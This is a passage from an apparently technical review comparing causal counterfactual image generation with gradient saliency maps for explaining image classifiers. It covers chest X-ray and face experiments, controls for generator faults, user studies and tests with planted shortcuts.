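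They worked with chest X-rays and assumed that race, sex and pleural effusion don't affect one another. After changing the patient's sex, they measured how well judges trained on real X-rays could read each attribute. The figures are AUCs in percent:

| Images | Race | Sex | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Sex changed, no extra training | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex changed, original extra training | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
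| Sex changed, modified extra training | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |

With the original extra training, the judges could predict race and effusion more easily from the generated images than from real ones. Suppose the judge gives an X-ray with a mild effusion a probability of 0.65. The recorded label is "effusion", so the extra training rewards the generator for pushing the probability towards 1, even when the user asked only to change race or sex. In the same way, the training makes healthy patients look healthier.

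This is a serious fault in an explanation. A classifier that misses the mild effusion in the real X-ray may detect the exaggerated one after the change of sex. Its label would then flip, making the classifier appear to depend on sex even if it doesn't.

The fix is to replace the recorded label with the judge's probability for the original image for any attribute that should stay the same. The target for the mild effusion is then 0.65 instead of 1. This cut the rise in the effusion AUC from 3.6 points to 0.3.

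Xia and colleagues also reversed the test by training new predictors on the counterfactuals and testing them on real X-rays. With the original extra training, a sex predictor trained on the images with changed sex had an AUC of only 79.6, although the first judge's AUC on such images was 99.8. The modified training raised the predictor's AUC to 90.0, still well below the 99.6 from training on real X-rays. The modified training also left the *requested* change exaggerated for two of the three attributes. The judge's AUC for race was 98.7 after a change of race, compared with 93.8 on real images, and its AUC for effusion was 98.1 after a change of disease status, compared with 94.2. These images could therefore make a classifier seem to depend on either attribute more than it does.

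Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any judge. They often use guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the attributes at each step:

guided estimate = plain estimate + ω × (estimate with attributes − plain estimate)

Classifier-free guidance multiplies the attributes' effect on an estimate by a weight ω, so a shift of 2 becomes 6 when ω is 3. The weight strengthens every attribute at once, including those that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) shows examples where only a smile was requested, but strong guidance made the faces older and added glasses.

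The method uses one weight for the changed attribute and its descendants and another for everything else. When sex was changed in chest X-rays, the AUC for the other attributes rose by 0.6 points with two weights and 10.7 with one. It rose by 9.0 for the hierarchical autoencoder with the original extra training and by 5.7 with the modified version. These figures use unguided diffusion as the baseline, so they aren't comparable with the earlier rise of 0.3. The method needs a causal graph to sort attributes into the two groups.

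### How far the generators have come

The hierarchical autoencoder of 2023 infers codes for an image from coarse to fine, and the spread it learns for each pixel can change with the attributes. In the earlier brain-scan example, the pixel is 130 and the decoder's average falls from 120 to 112. If the spread also falls from 5 to 3, the recovered noise is (130 − 120)/5 = 2 and the new pixel is 112 + 3 × 2 = 118. A constant spread would give 122.

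*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (Wu, McConnell and Iriondo, 2024) argues that a network trained only to reproduce images never has to change an attribute, so it can learn to ignore the attributes. Its method, VCI, generates counterfactuals during training. A discriminator compares them with real cases that have the new attribute, and an additional loss term encourages the encoder to infer the same noise from the counterfactual as from the original.

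The newest of these systems, *Causal-Adapter* (2026), keeps a pretrained text-to-image model fixed and trains a smaller network beside it. Each attribute gets its own token in the text input, and an extra training term keeps the tokens distinct. It infers the image's noise by running the diffusion process backwards, as semantic abduction does.

Results for adding or removing glasses and smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, allow a comparison. The F1 score combines missed changes and false detections into one figure, with 100 the best:

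| Generator | Glasses, F1 | Glasses, reversibility error | Smile, F1 | Smile, reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCI | 3.4 | – | 33.8 | – |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 65.3 | – | 75.3 | – |
| Semantic abduction, unguided | 93.3 | 0.048 | 92.3 | 0.039 |
| Semantic abduction, guided | 96.9 | 0.185 | 94.9 | 0.183 |
| Causal-Adapter | 99.3 | 0.049 | 94.2 | 0.028 |

Diffusion models made the requested changes much more reliably than the autoencoder. VCI's poor result is surprising because Wu and colleagues reported that it outperformed earlier methods on faces, and it produced the requested digit 92% of the time in the comparison with DiffSCM. A method's score on one dataset may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

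*Causal-Adapter* reports a large improvement in reversibility, but only over the guided version of semantic abduction. Its reversibility error for glasses is practically the same as that of the unguided version. Its advance is to combine this low error with a higher F1 score.

Other attributes remain difficult. On ordinary CelebA faces, Causal-Adapter's F1 score was 99.9 for changes of gender but 58.5 for age, 58.8 for baldness and 52.1 for beards. The hierarchical autoencoder scored slightly higher on age (65.4) and baldness (61.1), though *Causal-Adapter* attributes the autoencoder's scores to extra training with a judge, which it reports left artefacts in the pictures. Realism has improved more clearly. The FID, which measures how far generated images as a group differ from real ones, fell from 35.7 for the autoencoder to 8.2 for Causal-Adapter.

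These systems still make unrequested changes unless their designers take steps to prevent them. Adding a smile with semantic abduction sometimes removed hair or glasses, so the researchers also had the generator hold sex, lipstick, baldness and hats fixed. A basic version of Causal-Adapter gave women male facial features along with a beard. If Parafita and Vitrià had used such images to test how a classifier labels a particular woman with a beard, they would have learned how it labels a man's face. The full version of Causal-Adapter produced a bearded woman.

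### Counterfactual marginalisation

Ibrahim and colleagues call their test of a classifier's robustness counterfactual marginalisation, because it averages the classifier's output over attributes that shouldn't matter. From the 16 versions of each X-ray, which differ in age and sex, they compute

p̄ = average of g(x̂) over all versions

where g is the classifier's probability of disease. In their experiments every combination of age and sex has equal weight.

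Suppose a patient has the disease, the classifier gives the real X-ray a probability of 0.7, and four generated versions get 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. The average for the generated versions is 0.625. The loss on the real X-ray is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and the loss of the averaged prediction is −ln 0.625 = 0.47. Averaging the four losses instead gives 0.54, which is higher because it penalises the bad prediction of 0.3 more heavily. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the four versions changes the predicted label, so the flip rate is 25%.

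The flip rate doesn't require disease labels, so a hospital could use it on patients whose diagnosis is unknown. In the experiments, it tended to rise with the classifier's bias. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their stability measures correlated strongly with gaps in a classifier's performance between patient groups.

The size of the flip rate is harder to interpret. In one experiment, classifiers were trained on X-rays from one collection and tested on another. The classifier with no planted bias changed its label for 14.3% of the generated versions. The strongest bias towards women in the training data raised this only to 15.8%, and the strongest bias towards older patients to 17.4%. Adding a fixed amount to the first classifier's output for women instead raised the rate to 24.3%. Nothing else in the classifier changed, so the 10-point increase must come from the added dependence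 on sex.

The first 14.3% could reflect a real dependence on age and sex, generator faults, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues don't report a flip rate for images regenerated with the patient's own age and sex, which would have helped separate these explanations.

### Controls for generator faults

Several checks can help an auditor decide whether a change in the classifier's output comes from the requested attribute:

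| Control | Fault it can detect | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the image with no attribute changed | Blur and detail lost in every regeneration | Faults that appear only when an attribute changes |
| Change the attribute and change it back | Detail that the edit destroys | Unrequested changes that the return trip undoes |
| Run judges on the other attributes | Attributes that the edit adds, removes or exaggerates | Changes in unlisted attributes |
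| Change an effect and check its causes | Changes that spread from effects to causes | Other unrequested changes |
| Make random edits of equal size | A classifier that reacts to almost any edit | A particular unrequested change |
| Confine the edit to one region | Effects of changes elsewhere in the picture | Faults inside the region |

After the null intervention, the auditor should run the classifier as well as measure the distance between the images, because losing the one line that the classifier uses may barely change that distance. If the label flips at this stage, a later flip can't be credited to the attribute. A method that returns the original exactly by construction always passes this control, so the auditor has to rely on the other controls.

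Classifiers for the attributes that were not meant to change should score each generated image and its original. The scores should be compared pair by pair, because an average over the whole collection can hide changes in opposite directions. It also helps to use classifiers that were not used to train the generator, since the generator may have learned to get the intended scores from its training classifier by adding patterns that real images don't contain.

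The causal graph allows a more specific check, which is whether changing an attribute leaves its causes unchanged. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tests this on medical images, using separately trained predictors to measure the causes. In the digit example, where thickness affects brightness, setting brightness to 9 should leave thickness at 2. If the strokes also grow thicker, the generator is applying the correlation between the two attributes in both directions.

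To make random edits for comparison, the auditor measures how far the counterfactuals are from their originals, then alters the originals by the same distance in ways unrelated to the attribute. Smooth random patterns make a better comparison than independent noise on each pixel, which looks nothing like a generator's output. Suppose changing the sex shown in the images flips 14% of the classifier's labels. If random edits of equal size flip 13%, there is little evidence that the classifier depends on sex. If they flip 2%, the size of the edit alone probably doesn't explain the 14%, although the generator may have changed another attribute along with sex.

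Confining the edit to one region prevents some faults. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) uses automatic masks to restrict changes to the region that matters for an attribute. When tested on a model known to be biased, this method found biases closer to those found with real photographs than other generation methods did. A mask works well for glasses but poorly for age, which affects the whole face. It also blocks any real effects of the attribute outside the chosen region.

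## Experiments that compare the two kinds of explanation

To test which explanation is more faithful, we need a classifier whose dependencies we already know. We rarely have one for ordinary photographs because, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a trained network uses. The paper therefore places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and assumes that the classifier uses the region containing the shape. That region is treated as the correct answer when scoring a map, but it specifies only a location. A map that covers a filled circle scores well whether the classifier responded to the outline or the filling.

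*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews other ways to evaluate explanations. Some researchers write the classifier themselves as a set of rules, so they know exactly how it decides. This can be unfair to gradient methods, because a rule such as "positive if brightness exceeds 8" has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Others intervene on parts of the image and treat the change in the classifier's output as each part's true importance.

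Experiments must also use both kinds of explanation to answer the same question, such as whether a classifier depends more on an object's colour or on its shape. A counterfactual method changes each in turn and compares the classifier's outputs. A gradient can also measure sensitivity to colour if we know how each pixel changes when the object becomes slightly redder, and we can calculate those changes exactly for computer-generated images.

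Finally, the scoring must not reward an explanation for looking right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a counterfactual meant to turn "not smiling" into "smiling" that leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more opaque. The study calls this a "false" counterfactual, but if the classifier uses the watermark, the counterfactual is faithful. Bender and colleagues similarly argue that a low-quality image that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses is more valuable than a better-looking one that doesn't.

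### The Morpho-MNIST study

Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, come closest to testing the methods in this report together. They used a version of the Morpho-MNIST handwritten digits that controls slant as well as thickness and brightness. They trained two causal generators, one based on the autoencoder design of Pawlowski and colleagues and the other on ImageCFGen, and used them to explain a small network that recognises digits. They propose three methods.

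**Saliency maps on counterfactual images.** The first method recovers a digit's noise, generates versions with different values of one attribute, and maps each version with a gradient-based form of SHAP. As one 4 became thicker, the regions that supported "4" and those that supported "9" began to swap, which suggests that the classifier was confusing the two. Strong slants made a 6 easier to confuse with other digits. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues judged the maps by eye, which is unreliable. They describe the supporting regions as stronger for thin strokes in the text, but as growing with thickness in the caption of the same figure.

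They also used a contrastive explainer, which looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the label. Thin digits needed more pixels than thick ones. Since thickening a digit also brightens it, they suspect brightness caused the difference. Thickening the digit while holding brightness fixed would have tested this.

**Scores for attributes.** The second method turns the image classifier f into a classifier of attributes:

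f̂(a) = average of f(G(z, a)) over random noise z

Here G is the generator and a is the list of attributes. SHAP then divides the output of f̂ among the attributes. It generally assigned more importance to slant and thickness than to brightness. This method uses a causal generator, but it draws fresh noise for each image instead of recovering it by abduction, and it averages only four draws.

**A search for counterfactuals.** The third method recovers the noise and then searches for a change that produces a chosen label. It minimises

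λ × (highest score of any other label − score of the target label) + ‖x′ − x‖₁

where x is the original image, x′ the counterfactual, and λ is set to 10. The search changes only the digit class given to the generator, which can be a blend, such as part 4 and part 9. One version follows the gradient of this formula. The other needs no gradient and increases the share of the target digit in small steps until the classifier changes its label.

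Both versions used abduction, but the generator determines what changes when a 4 becomes a 9. Even if the classifier tells the two apart by a single stroke, the generator changes everything that usually differs between them. The result shows how much like a 9 the digit must become before the label changes, but not which of the changes to the image caused the new label.

Taylor-Melanson and colleagues compared this method with two explainers from OmniXAI, an open-source toolkit. One searches for a small change to the pixels, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, and the other is the contrastive explainer. The main measure, IM1, uses two autoencoders, one trained only on the target digit and the other only on the original digit:

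IM1 = (error of the target digit's autoencoder) / (error of the original digit's autoencoder)

Each error is the squared difference between the counterfactual and the autoencoder's reproduction of it. If the errors are 6 and 10, IM1 is 6/10 = 0.6, and the image looks more like the target digit than the original digit.

| Method | Abduction | Average IM1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial generator, gradient search | Yes | 0.65 |
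| Autoencoder, gradient search | Yes | 0.65 |
| Adversarial generator, stepwise search | Yes | 1.11 |
| Autoencoder, stepwise search | Yes | 1.24 |
| OmniXAI contrastive | No | 1.54 |
| OmniXAI counterfactual | No | 2.89 |

The causal methods clearly produced more recognisable digits, and Taylor-Melanson and colleagues present this as a result about interpretability. But IM1 doesn't measure faithfulness, because its formula doesn't include the classifier. A given image would have the same IM1 even if we replaced the classifier with one that assigned labels at random.

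A precise explanation can score worse on this measure. The stepwise search stops as soon as the label changes, so its images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. They score worse than the gradient-search images, which are closer to a typical example of the target digit.

The study also doesn't rank gradient saliency. It uses SHAP maps to illustrate the counterfactuals but never scores the maps, and neither OmniXAI baseline is a gradient saliency map. The researchers knew how the digits were made but not which features their classifier had learned to use, so they couldn't check a map or a counterfactual against those features.

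### Agreement with a second classifier

Taylor-Melanson and colleagues also used an "oracle" score, the share of counterfactuals that a second classifier labels the same way as the first. The second classifier differs only in its random starting weights. Their gradient search again had the best average score over ten runs with different oracles. They reason that frequent disagreement between the two classifiers means the changes must be specific to the first one's weights and therefore adversarial, but the explanation is supposed to explain those weights.

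Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 images by the shape of the mouth and the other 30 by a watermark, while the oracle uses only the mouth. A perfectly faithful method changes the mouth in the 70 images and the watermark in the other 30. The oracle's label changes only for the 70, so the score is 70%. Another method changes both features in every image. Both classifiers' labels then change every time, so the score is 100%, even though the images don't show which feature the classifier used.

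The score can also miss a shortcut that both classifiers share. If the watermark accompanied smiles in the training data, both are likely to learn it, and the oracle will agree with the first classifier on a counterfactual that changes only the watermark. Agreement is therefore better evidence that classifiers trained on the same data share a dependence than that an explanation is faithful to one of them. The non-adversarial rate that Bender and colleagues use has the same limitation.

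### Counterfactuals and saliency maps on chest X-rays

*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2021) compares a counterfactual method with saliency maps on a measure that depends on the classifier. The method's generator gradually changes an X-ray until the classifier's predicted probability of a disease reaches a chosen level. It does not use a causal graph or abduction under an SCM, but an encoder carries over the patient's anatomy, and extra training terms help preserve objects such as pacemakers.

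For each X-ray, they generated one version that the classifier considered normal and one that it considered diseased, and used the absolute difference between the two as a saliency map. They ran a deletion test on each map, filling the removed pixels from their surroundings. The table gives the average area under the curve for 500 X-rays, where lower is better. eLRP passes the output's score back through the network, layer by layer.

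| Map | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion | Oedema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual difference | 0.040 | 0.023 | 0.083 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| eLRP | 0.071 | 0.033 | 0.055 |

The difference map did best for two diseases, although its lead over Grad-CAM was small for one of them, an enlarged heart. It did worst for the third disease. This is fair evidence that the generator often changes regions that affect the classifier, but not that counterfactuals are generally more faithful than saliency maps.

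A difference map is also an incomplete summary of a counterfactual. It leaves out the classifier's gradient, so a pixel that changes a lot gets a high score even if the classifier ignores it. It also loses the counterfactual's main advantage over a saliency map, the ability to show what changed.

Singla and colleagues also checked their images against medical knowledge. When the generator changed an X-ray to suggest an enlarged heart, the heart became wider relative to the chest. This makes the images plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier measures heart width. The generator learns from real X-rays grouped by the classifier's output, so it may reproduce any feature that tends to accompany a high score, even one the classifier ignores.

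Another of their comparisons shows that realistic images don't necessarily explain a classifier faithfully. CycleGAN, a network that translates between two groups of images, produced by far the most realistic X-rays, but those X-rays changed the classifier's prediction only 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 91% to 98% for the new method.

### What people learn from the explanations

Singla and colleagues needed no human judges, but Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, asked people to predict what a classifier would do. The researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia and modified CycleGAN to generate images that would change the network's decision. The images changed it 94.7% of the time. The method used no SCM or abduction.

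Each of 118 participants, few of whom had experience in healthcare, saw one of three kinds of explanation for 12 X-rays. One group saw counterfactuals, and another saw maps from LRP, the family of methods that includes eLRP. The third saw maps from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights whole regions. The classifier was wrong on half the X-rays, so participants couldn't do well just by diagnosing them correctly.

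The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions much more accurately than each of the other groups, with a lead of about 1.5 standard deviations. But this group could infer the decisions more easily, without learning how the classifier had reached them. A counterfactual shows the opposite of the classifier's decision, so if the lungs became cloudier as participants moved the slider, the classifier had probably called the original healthy.

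Participants also described what they thought the classifier used to make its decisions. Mertes and colleagues gave credit for mentioning cloudiness, because the training labels were based on it. The counterfactual group again did better, while people in the other groups often mentioned the abdomen, spine or armpits, which earned no credit. However, nobody had checked whether the classifier used those regions, so some of the uncredited answers may have been correct.

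A smaller study used experts and maps closer to this report's subject. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) showed two radiologists 240 positive predictions, half of them wrong. They saw each prediction once with three gradient maps (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) and once with a counterfactual video. An autoencoder without an SCM generated the videos. On a five-point scale, the videos raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 and in wrong ones by 0.04. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

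The videos could still expose some of the classifier's errors. In some X-rays, the classifier had mistaken an implanted port for a mass, and the video showed the port shrinking. But a radiologist's confidence in a prediction is a poor measure of an explanation's faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may show a shadow that looks convincingly like disease and so increase that confidence.

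### A user study with a measured answer key

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated their own pictures for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* to avoid the problem of an unknown classifier. Each picture shows an abstract animal made of eight blocks, and the position of its legs determines which of two species it belongs to. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to the species, while the background and posture were not.

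To check whether the network had learned these relationships, they changed one attribute at a time, redrew the picture and ran the classifier on both versions. The redrawn picture is a causal counterfactual that doesn't require recovering noise, because the drawing program already has every value it needs.

The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image into a list of features z and can turn those features back into exactly one image. Its score is w·z + b, so adding αw to z changes the score by α(w·w). Inverting the new features gives the counterfactual image. This method leaves the components of z orthogonal to w unchanged, but it uses no causal model, so it isn't abduction in Pearl's sense.

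In the main study, 240 people judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier, and the researchers analysed 192 of them. One group saw the counterfactuals. A baseline group saw only ordinary pictures, sorted by the classifier's score. The first two columns of figures describe the classifier, and the last two give the share of correct answers:

| Attribute | Labels flipped by changing it | Change in score explained by a straight line | Counterfactual group | Baseline group |
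|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 75.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 30.7% | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.6% | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 70.4% |

Overall, the counterfactual group was right 84.5% of the time and the baseline group 80.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the dependence on colour, but the background also changed very slightly in the generated images, and twelve participants noticed this and wrongly concluded that the background mattered. An unrequested change in a generated image can therefore mislead people even when it is much smaller than the requested one.

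The answer key is debatable, though. It lists block shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, yet bending the animal flipped almost as many labels as changing its blocks, so someone who said that posture mattered was partly right. The difference is that changing the shape tended to move the score in a consistent direction.

A third group in Sixt and colleagues' study saw highlighted regions for concepts that an algorithm had found automatically. Its members were right only 32.2% of the time, worse than guessing. One participant complained that a highlighted animal could mean colour, shape or rotation. Saliency maps have the same ambiguity, but the study did not test them, so it doesn't measure how much the ambiguity would hinder their users.

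### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) gave saliency maps a harder test than the earlier randomisation checks in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added shortcuts to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

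To confirm that a classifier had learned a shortcut, they added it to images from other classes. They called the classifier reliant if more than 85% of those images moved to the planted class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut. They then compared four gradient methods with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table shows the similarity, where 1 means identical, for images that contain the tag:

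| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal classifier than in the one that relied on the tag. This is strong evidence that a bright region doesn't prove the classifier's decision depends on that region. The maps may still be accurate, because a normal classifier may respond weakly to a tag without changing its label. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

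Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of images without the tag don't reveal the problem. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the reliant and normal classifiers' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak by their rule of thumb. So the maps differed, but someone auditing a single classifier has nothing to compare them with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a related design but argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

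In another experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. People who saw no explanation gave it a median of 4. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. These ratings may not measure what people understood, because users in pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

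The study tested no counterfactual explainer, but it confirmed the shortcuts with a counterfactual test, adding the tag to an image and running the classifier again. This test separated the classifiers far more clearly than the saliency maps did, but it works only if someone has thought of the tag. A deep SCM has the same limitation, because if the tag isn't one of its attributes, abduction treats it as part of the image's noise and a perfect generator preserves it in every counterfactual. A saliency map of a tagged image can draw attention to the tag even if no one has thought to test for it.

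More recent tests with planted shortcuts mostly compare counterfactual methods with one another. In Bender and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the shortcut predicted the label in 98% of the training images of squares and faces, and in all the training images of tissue samples. They balanced the test images so that a classifier relying on the shortcut would do badly. This design makes the correct explanation much clearer than ordinary photographs do, but none of the methods they compared used an SCM. Xing and colleagues did use abduction under an SCM when they tested classifiers that relied on the X-ray's view.

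*RoentMod* uses the two kinds of explanation together. A text-prompted generator adds a disease to a healthy X-ray, and the researchers measure how much a classifier's scores for that disease and others change. They use saliency maps to check whether the added disease caused the changes. If a map highlights another part of the X-ray, the generator may have altered something there too.

### No test yet of a degraded causal model

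No published experiment appears to score both causal counterfactuals and gradient saliency for faithfulness while making the causal model progressively worse. The closest studies each lack part of the design:

| Study | Abduction under an SCM | Scored saliency maps | Known classifier dependencies | Weakened the causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor-Melanson and colleagues | Yes, in two of three methods | No | No | No |
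| Singla and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Had none |
| Mertes and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Had none |
| Sixt and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Had none |
| Adebayo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Had none |
| Bjøru and colleagues | For attributes only | TCAV only, no answer key | No | Yes |

Bjøru and colleagues had no ground truth for their comparison with Grad-CAM and TCAV. Pawlowski and colleagues also weakened a causal model and knew the true counterfactuals, but they did not explain a classifier.

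An experiment could use the S-shaped brightness rule for digits to measure how far a gradient estimate is from the actual change in a classifier's output. Suppose a digit has thickness 2 and noise 0, and the classifier's output is the digit's brightness. Raising the thickness to 3 raises the output by 88. A gradient estimate that uses the correct rate of change at thickness 2 predicts a rise of only 75, because it treats the curve as a straight line.

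Now suppose the causal model has learned the wrong coefficient for thickness, which should be 2. Abduction still makes the model fit the original digit exactly, but the predicted rise changes:

| Coefficient in the causal model | Predicted rise | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 80 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 68 | 21 |
| Gradient estimate with the correct local change | 75 | 13 |

The counterfactual is more accurate while the coefficient stays between about 1.67 and 2, and the gradient estimate is more accurate below that. A full experiment would look for the point where the two are equally accurate in trained networks, and would also vary the arrows, the recovered noise and the generator. The gradient estimate has an advantage here because we gave it the correct local change in brightness. For real photographs, that change would also have to come from a causal model and generator, so the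 gradient estimate would contain some of their errors.
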